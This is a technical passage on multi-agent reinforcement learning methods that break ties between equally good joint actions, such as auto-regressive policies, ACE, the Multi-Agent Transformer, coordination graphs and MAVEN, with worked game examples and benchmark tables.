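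The entropy bonus that ruins performance in the XOR game can help agents from separate training runs cooperate. With a coefficient of 0.05, ordinary PPO agents from separate runs cooperated almost perfectly in Hanabi, and Forkel and colleagues report that they outperformed the specialised methods. The approach requires the game to have a good policy that does not depend on arbitrary labels. In Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all runs agree led to an extremely poor policy.

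Teams that train separately usually also have different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, trained Other-Play agents for Yokai with 22 variants of the software and kept the 11 that played well enough with their own partners. Agents from different runs of the same variant scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different variants scored 4.85. Differences in code therefore did not measurably worsen coordination, at least for this game and algorithm.

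Other-Play can't solve the XOR game. Swapping the labels of both agents' actions leaves the game unchanged, so the objective averages the payoffs with and without a swap for the partner:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[J(p,q) + J(p,1-q)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The result is the same for every p and q, so training cannot improve it. Unlike the lever game, the XOR game has no safe option outside the tie. Two agents that have not trained together can do better than 0.5 only if they already share a way to tell the roles and actions apart, or if one sees the other's choice before acting.

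## Letting one agent's choice depend on another's

In the XOR game, where two agents must choose different actions, the difficulty disappears if agent 2 sees agent 1's choice before acting. Agent 1 can take either action, and agent 2 then takes the other. The game still has two tied optima, but the team no longer has to settle on one beforehand, because the second choice depends on the first. Researchers have tried several ways of creating such a dependence, and they require the agents to share quite different things while acting:

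| Approach | What the agents share when they act |
|---|---|
| Choosing in order | Every action, passed on to the agents that choose later |
| Choosing in order during training only | Nothing |
| Values for pairs of agents | Messages about the value of each action |
| Action graphs | Information computed from all agents' observations |
| A common signal | One random draw per episode |

### Choosing in order

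Any joint policy for two agents is the product of one agent's policy and the other's response:

$$\pi(a_1, a_2) = \pi(a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid a_1)$$

Independent policies leave out the second factor's dependence on agent 1's action. With that dependence, agent 1 can toss a coin in the XOR game and agent 2 can take the remaining action, so the team uses both optima equally often and never fails. Fu and colleagues call the version for n agents an auto-regressive policy, the term for language models that generate text one word at a time. Each agent receives the earlier agents' choices as extra inputs but still outputs k probabilities, one for each of its own actions. If every agent sees the full state, a policy of this form can represent any joint policy.

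In the permutation game, all n agents must choose different actions. If the agents choose in turn, the first can pick uniformly among n actions, the second among the n − 1 that remain, and so on, so each of the n! optima has probability 1/n!. This policy has entropy log n!, or 3.18 for four agents, the maximum for a policy that never fails. Optimal independent policies have zero entropy, because an agent that randomizes between two actions could clash with another agent. When Fu and colleagues trained an auto-regressive policy with four agents, it used all 24 optima over 1,000 evaluation episodes, whereas separate policies settle on one.

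Both teams earn the same reward, so policy gradient has no reason to preserve the variety. If agent 2 always takes the action that agent 1 leaves, the team earns 1 whatever probability agent 1 gives to action 1. The return is flat in that probability, and noise in training can carry it to 0 or 1. Fu and colleagues therefore used three additional techniques in the Bridge game, where two agents must cross a narrow bridge in opposite directions. They measured the entropy of the policy when both agents stand at the ends of the bridge:

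| Policy | Entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Auto-regressive, all techniques | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Without random order | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Without attention | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Without multi-step optimisation | 0.02 | 0.01 |

An even choice between two joint actions has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so a value of 0.74 fits a policy that keeps both solutions and occasionally does something else. Multi-step optimisation made the most difference. It adds up n policy gradients, the first for the first agent's choice alone, the second for the first two choices, and so on. This gives the earliest choice n times the weight of the last. The other two techniques are drawing a new order at every step and using attention, which weighs the network's inputs against each other. Without either of these, the average entropy fell only a little but varied widely, which suggests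 that some runs kept both solutions and others lost one.

With the auto-regressive policy, two marines on a StarCraft map learned to stand still and fire in turn, so that the enemy kept changing direction and reached neither. Fu and colleagues never saw this behaviour from independent policies. However, the auto-regressive policy requires every agent to broadcast its action, and it learns more slowly, particularly in large teams. They recommend it for finding diverse behaviour, not for cases where reward is the only goal.

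### Q-learning one agent at a time

Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *ACE*, apply the same idea to Q-learning. They divide each step of the task into n smaller ones, in each of which a single agent chooses. A network learns the value V of the state together with the choices made so far. Leaving out discounting between the choices, the targets are

$$y(s, a_1, \dots, a_i) = \begin{cases} \max_{a_{i+1}} V(s, a_1, \dots, a_{i+1}) & \text{if } i < n \\ r + \gamma \max_{a'_1} V(s', a'_1) & \text{if } i = n \end{cases}$$

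In the XOR game, V(1) and V(2) are both 1, so agent 1 can break the tie either way. If it takes action 1, agent 2 compares V(1, 1) = 0 with V(1, 2) = 1 and takes action 2. This approach needs neither a mixer nor IGM. When the values are exact, maximising over one agent's action at a time gives the same result as searching all joint actions, so finding the greedy joint action takes no more evaluations than with separate utilities.

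The published update also multiplies by γ between one agent's choice and the next. With five agents and γ = 0.99, the discount over a full step of the task is therefore 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951. Larger teams thus discount future rewards more heavily, although the ranking of joint actions with the same reward and next state doesn't change.

In one experiment, two spiders on a grid had to corner a fly that avoids them. Li and colleagues calculated the best possible policy and measured how many more steps each method needed on average:

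| Method | Extra steps, 5 × 5 grid | Extra steps, 7 × 7 grid |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| QMIX | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| QTRAN | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| ACE | 0.04 | 0.07 |

ACE also needed 40 to 53 per cent fewer samples than the others to catch the fly within ten steps every time. The spiders can swap roles, so the task has symmetric solutions, but the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of resolving ties from other benefits of choosing in order.

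On eight difficult StarCraft maps, ACE reached a win rate of 100 per cent in almost every case, well ahead of a tuned QMIX and a version of MAPPO. ACE uses the observations of all agents, but it stayed ahead when Li and colleagues gave the competing methods the same information. Part of its lead came from a network design that represents how an action affects its target, though a version without this feature still clearly beat QMIX on both maps tested. Shuffling the order of the agents made little difference.

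### The Multi-Agent Transformer and its successors

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) use a Transformer to choose the agents' actions one at a time. An encoder reads the observations of all agents, and a decoder then produces each agent's action in turn, using the earlier agents' actions as input. In training, the actions are already known, so the network can process all agents in parallel.

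The method is based on a decomposition of the advantage, which here compares an action with the average under the current policy instead of with the best action:

$$A(\mathbf{o}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(\mathbf{o}, a_1, \dots, a_m)$$

Each term is the change in expected return when agent m's choice becomes known, given the earlier ones. Suppose both agents choose uniformly at random in the XOR game, for an average return of 0.5, and they play (1, 2). Learning that agent 1 took action 1 leaves the expected return at 0.5, so the first term is 0. Learning that agent 2 took action 2 raises it to 1, so the second term is 0.5. The decomposition is exact for any order of agents, so a team improves if each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage.

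Wen and colleagues compared the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) with a variant that has a separate actor for each agent, and with MAPPO and QMIX. These are some of the StarCraft win rates, in per cent:

| Map | MAT | Separate actors | MAPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.6 | 83.1 | 88.2 | 75.8 |
| 25m | 100.0 | 86.9 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 100.0 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 39.2 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 98.8 | 93.8 | 88.4 | 9.7 |
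| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 96.5 | 85.3 | 84.3 | 68.8 |

MAT beat the variant with separate actors on ten of the 15 maps and tied with it on the other five. However, MAT's agents receive their teammates' observations as well as the earlier actions, while fully decentralised actors receive neither, so the gap measures the combined value of both kinds of information.

Zhao, Gao and Li (2026), in *Bridging MARL to SARL*, argue that the order of choices can mislead training. Their example is this game, in which agent 1 chooses first:

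| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −100 | 100 |

If agent 1 tries B and agent 2 responds with A, the team loses 100. MAT's loss function uses the joint advantage for every agent instead of the separate terms, so it also penalises agent 1 for agent 2's mistake. Agent 1 may then stop trying B before agent 2 has learned the right response. On average the problem is mild, because B becomes agent 1's better choice once agent 2 responds to it with B at least 51 per cent of the time. The main risk is a few unlucky samples early in training.

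Some later methods try to find a better order. *PMAT* (2025) learns to rank the agents, and *AOAD-MAT* (2025) predicts after each choice which agent should go next, although the user must still specify the first. Other methods address speed, such as Sable, the model on which *Oryx* (2025) builds, where the computation needed to choose actions grows only linearly with the number of agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses diffusion, which refines a joint action over several rounds, to avoid what it calls an "artificial causal ordering".

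Zhao and colleagues' own method removes the order of actions. Their network first computes a consensus vector c, intended to summarise the team's strategy, and all agents then choose at once:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \pi(c \mid \mathbf{o}) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid \mathbf{o}, c)$$

The method reportedly achieves better results than earlier sequential and centralised methods on StarCraft, simulated robots and football. It is for tasks where one controller observes everything, such as dispatching a fleet of taxis.

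Treating the agents as an unordered set can keep them from coordinating reliably when their roles are interchangeable. In the XOR game, two agents with identical observations would have the same internal representation and the same c, so their action probabilities would also be the same. They would fail at least half of the time, like any two agents with one shared policy. Adding an agent identifier to each observation removes this limit but makes the policy depend on arbitrary labels again.

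Thakur and Singhal (2026), in *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough*, observed a similar problem in training. They trained a Transformer policy to spread three agents over three landmarks, with a penalty for reacting to the order of the agents' observations. A small penalty reduced the share of greedy actions that changed with the order from 50 to 20 per cent, but it raised the share of steps on which all three agents chose the same action from 19 to 74 per cent. With four agents, the same penalty made them all choose the same action on every step. That policy still had the highest return in the four-agent comparison, which used only one run per setting, so the experiment shows a loss of variety more clearly than a loss of performance.

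### Choosing in order only during training

*Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) points out that policies that take other agents' earlier actions as input cannot run on agents that act separately. Ye and colleagues therefore have agents choose in sequence during training, then train separate policies to imitate the result (distillation).

Their transformation turns the team's task into a task for a single agent that makes n choices per step. The state includes the choices already made, and the reward arrives after the last one. Unlike ACE, the method uses a discount of $\gamma^{1/n}$ per choice, so a full step has the original discount γ. Each policy's return is then its return in the team task multiplied by the constant $\gamma^{(n-1)/n}$, so the ranking of policies is unchanged. (The published theorem has the sign of this exponent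 reversed.) The transformation moves complexity from the actions to the states. With seven agents and six actions each, every original state becomes 55,987 states.

Ye and colleagues prove that any single-agent algorithm guaranteed to be optimal keeps that guarantee under this transformation if all agents see the full state. Having the agents choose in order helps in the game with 10, 5 and 1 on the diagonal and −30 elsewhere, where separate policies can get stuck at (B, B). In the sequential version, agent 2 can learn to answer A with A while still answering B with B, and agent 1 can then switch to A without a penalty.

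Distillation can undo this coordination if the joint policy still mixes tied optima. With $\pi_{joint}$ for the joint policy and $\pi_i$ for the separate ones, the practical version of the method minimises

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a} \sim \pi_{joint}} \sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

In the XOR game, suppose the joint policy plays (1, 2) and (2, 1) equally often. If p is the probability that agent 1's separate policy gives to action 1, agent 1's part of the loss is

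$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

The loss for agent 1 is lowest at p = 1/2, and the same holds for agent 2. Each agent therefore picks independently between its two actions with equal probability, so a joint policy that always earns 1 becomes a pair of policies that earn 0.5 on average. A pair that always played (1, 2) would earn 1, but its loss would be infinite because it gives no probability to the actions in (2, 1).

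The joint policy therefore has to commit to one optimum first. If it plays (1, 2) with probability w and (2, 1) otherwise, the separate policies succeed with probability $w^2 + (1-w)^2$:

| Share of (1, 2) in the joint policy | Success after distillation |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% |

One remedy is to imitate only the joint policy's greedy choices, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Another is to reverse the Kullback–Leibler divergence used in training. The loss above is, up to a constant, the divergence from the joint policy to the separate ones, which penalises the separate policies for leaving out anything the joint policy does. The reverse divergence penalises them for doing anything the joint policy never does. It is infinite for the coin tosses and log 2 for a pair that always plays (1, 2), so minimising it would favour committing to one joint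 action.

Ye and colleagues found that, on both StarCraft and football, the separate policies distilled from the joint policy performed about as well as it did. The separate policies outperformed MAPPO on four of six StarCraft maps and in the most challenging of three football scenarios, with three runs per method. Distillation may have had little effect on performance because the joint policies were already nearly deterministic, or because the tasks seldom require agents to break a tie at the same moment.

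Li and colleagues also distilled ACE, with similarly small losses. Each agent learns the value of its own actions when the other agents take their actions from the greedy joint action. In the XOR game, this works if ACE always breaks the tie between the optimal joint actions the same way. If it always chooses (1, 2), agent 1 learns a value of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. If ACE alternated between the optimal joint actions, both values would average 0.5 and agent 1's actions would be tied again.

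### Values for pairs of agents

A coordination graph keeps the agents' separate utilities and adds values for pairs of agents. Leaving out constants that average the terms, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Graph Policies*, write the joint value as

$$Q_{tot}(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_i Q_i(a_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} Q_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

where the second sum runs over the pairs that the graph connects. One connection is enough to represent the XOR game exactly. The utilities can all be zero, and $Q_{12}$ can be the payoff table itself.

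The agents must then exchange messages to find the maximum. For each of agent 1's actions, agent 2 reports the best total the pair could still reach. In the XOR game, that total is 1 for both actions, so agent 1 remains indifferent, as agent 2 would if agent 1 reported to it. To break the tie, agent 1 must also announce its choice, or the agents need a small shared bonus, such as 0.01 for agent 1 taking action 1, that makes one optimum slightly better.

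Pairwise values are also useful in the permutation game. Let the joint value be 1 minus the number of pairs that choose the same action. All n! optima have the correct value of 1, and every failure has a value of 0 or less. Some failures get a value that is too low, for example −2 instead of 0 when three agents choose the same action, but these errors don't affect the maximum. The equality reading of IGM rules out pairwise values like these.

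Gupta and colleagues prove that pairwise values are not always enough. In their example, at least three agents choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if an even number of them choose 1. With uniform data, the best pairwise fit gives every joint action a value of 0.5, just as VDN's best fit does in the XOR game. With three agents, knowing two of the actions doesn't help predict the reward here. Adding values for larger groups solves the problem, but a table for k agents needs one entry for each of their joint actions. Even with only pairwise values, finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in general when the graph contains cycles. Storage is less of a problem, since seven fully connected agents with six actions each need 798 entries.

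### Action-Graph Policies

Gupta and colleagues' own method lets all agents act simultaneously. It builds a graph with one node for each action of each agent, and describes each node by the agent's observation and the action. Attention then passes information between all the nodes. The network combines the results into a context $\kappa_i$ for each agent, and each agent uses its utilities $Q_i(h_i, \kappa_i, a_i)$ to choose an action. The agents share information about their observations and options, but not their final choices.

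In the main test, each of six agents sees its own random number between 0 and 1, and exactly the two agents with the highest numbers must act. Action-Graph Policies succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time. The other methods ranged from 23.2 per cent for QMIX to 45.0 per cent for Deep Coordination Graphs, a neural version of the pairwise approach. When the connections between agents were removed, the success of Action-Graph Policies fell to the level of independent methods. With the connections, the method also had the highest final return, averaged over five runs, on six tasks with moving agents.

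Gupta and colleagues give 32.9 per cent as the limit for independent policies. Agents reach this if each acts when its number is above 2/3, but the derivation assumes that all agents act with the same probability. Without that assumption, exactly two agents would act every time if the same two were always chosen to act, though they would be the right two in only one round in 15 on average. The limit does not apply to Deep Coordination Graphs because its agents exchange messages, which may be why it exceeded the limit.

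The difficulty in this test comes more from missing information than from tied optima. Any six different numbers have only one correct pair, and an agent that knows all six can work out whether it belongs to that pair. In the XOR game, the agents observe nothing, so they have nothing useful to share. As defined, the network would give both agents the same context and utilities, so they would choose the same action unless their inputs included an agent ID.

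The theory also assumes more randomness than the method's definition provides. In one proof, the agents use a shared random draw to choose, with equal probability, which of them should act. But the network computes the contexts deterministically from the observations, so once the observations are fixed, each agent still draws independently. Sharing observations lets the method represent more than ordinary independent policies can, but it does not let the method alternate between tied optima in a game with nothing to observe.

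Theorem 3.2 in *Action-Graph Policies* also needs a correction. It states that a value decomposition can represent a joint value exactly even though the agents' greedy choices miss its maximum. The proof describes the joint value as a sum of the agents' utilities, but greedy choices always maximise a pure sum, as they do in VDN. The example works only because it adds a term for the pair:

| Joint action | Sum of utilities | Pair term | Joint value |
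|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

If the agents look only at their utilities, they play (1, 1) and miss the optimum at (0, 0). The theorem therefore holds for a coordination graph whose agents ignore the pair term when they act, but agents in a coordination graph normally exchange messages to account for it. The table also has a single optimum, so different utilities would lead the agents to it.

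### A shared random signal

In *MAVEN*, Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) correlate the agents' choices with one random draw. At the start of each episode, a separate policy draws a signal z, which all agents receive. Their utilities depend on z, and each agent then takes its own greedy action until the episode ends. The joint policy is

$$\pi(\mathbf{a}) = \sum_z p(z) \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid z)$$

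With two shared signals, a team can solve the XOR game by playing (1, 2) after one and (2, 1) after the other. This always succeeds and uses both optima, although the agents never see each other's actions. The signals could even be a sequence of random numbers agreed on beforehand, as long as the draw doesn't depend on the starting state. But an optimal team always plays the same joint action after a given signal, so it can't use more optima than it has signals. Covering all the optima of the four-agent permutation game therefore takes at least 24 signals, while an auto-regressive policy can cover them without signals.

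For each signal z, MAVEN learns a joint value with QMIX's monotonic mixer, so some signals could lead to a bad fit in which both agents prefer the same action. But the policy that draws z learns from the team's actual returns, so it can learn to avoid those signals. The training objective also rewards mutual information between z and the team's behaviour, so an observer should be able to infer z from what the agents do. Without this reward, all signals could produce the same behaviour.

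Mahajan and colleagues designed MAVEN to improve exploration, and their examples have unique optima. In one game, two agents each choose A, B or C. They earn 10.4 for (A, A), 0 if one plays A and the other B, and 10 otherwise. With uniform data, QMIX valued (C, C) at 11.87 and (A, A) at 6.08. Their theorem implies that QMIX would still rank a worse joint action above (A, A) if the payoff for (A, A) were raised to any value below 15. They also argue that more random exploration can make QMIX less likely to find the best joint action, because the extra data pull its restricted fit towards the wrong one.

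A persistent signal lets the team follow one plan for a whole episode instead of making isolated random moves. In a ten-step game where the best possible return is 13, MAVEN had a median return of 13 over 20 runs, while QMIX plateaued at 10. Mahajan and colleagues also report gains on StarCraft.

Game theorists call a related arrangement a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Fu and colleagues connect to the XOR game. A device draws a joint action at random and shows each player only its own part. This is an equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. An even draw between (1, 2) and (2, 1) qualifies because when one agent is assigned action 1, its partner is assigned action 2, so disobeying would reduce the reward from 1 to 0. MAVEN's signal can serve as this device. But an equilibrium need not be good for the team. Two independent coin tosses also form one, since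 neither agent can raise the average reward above 0.5 while the other keeps tossing.
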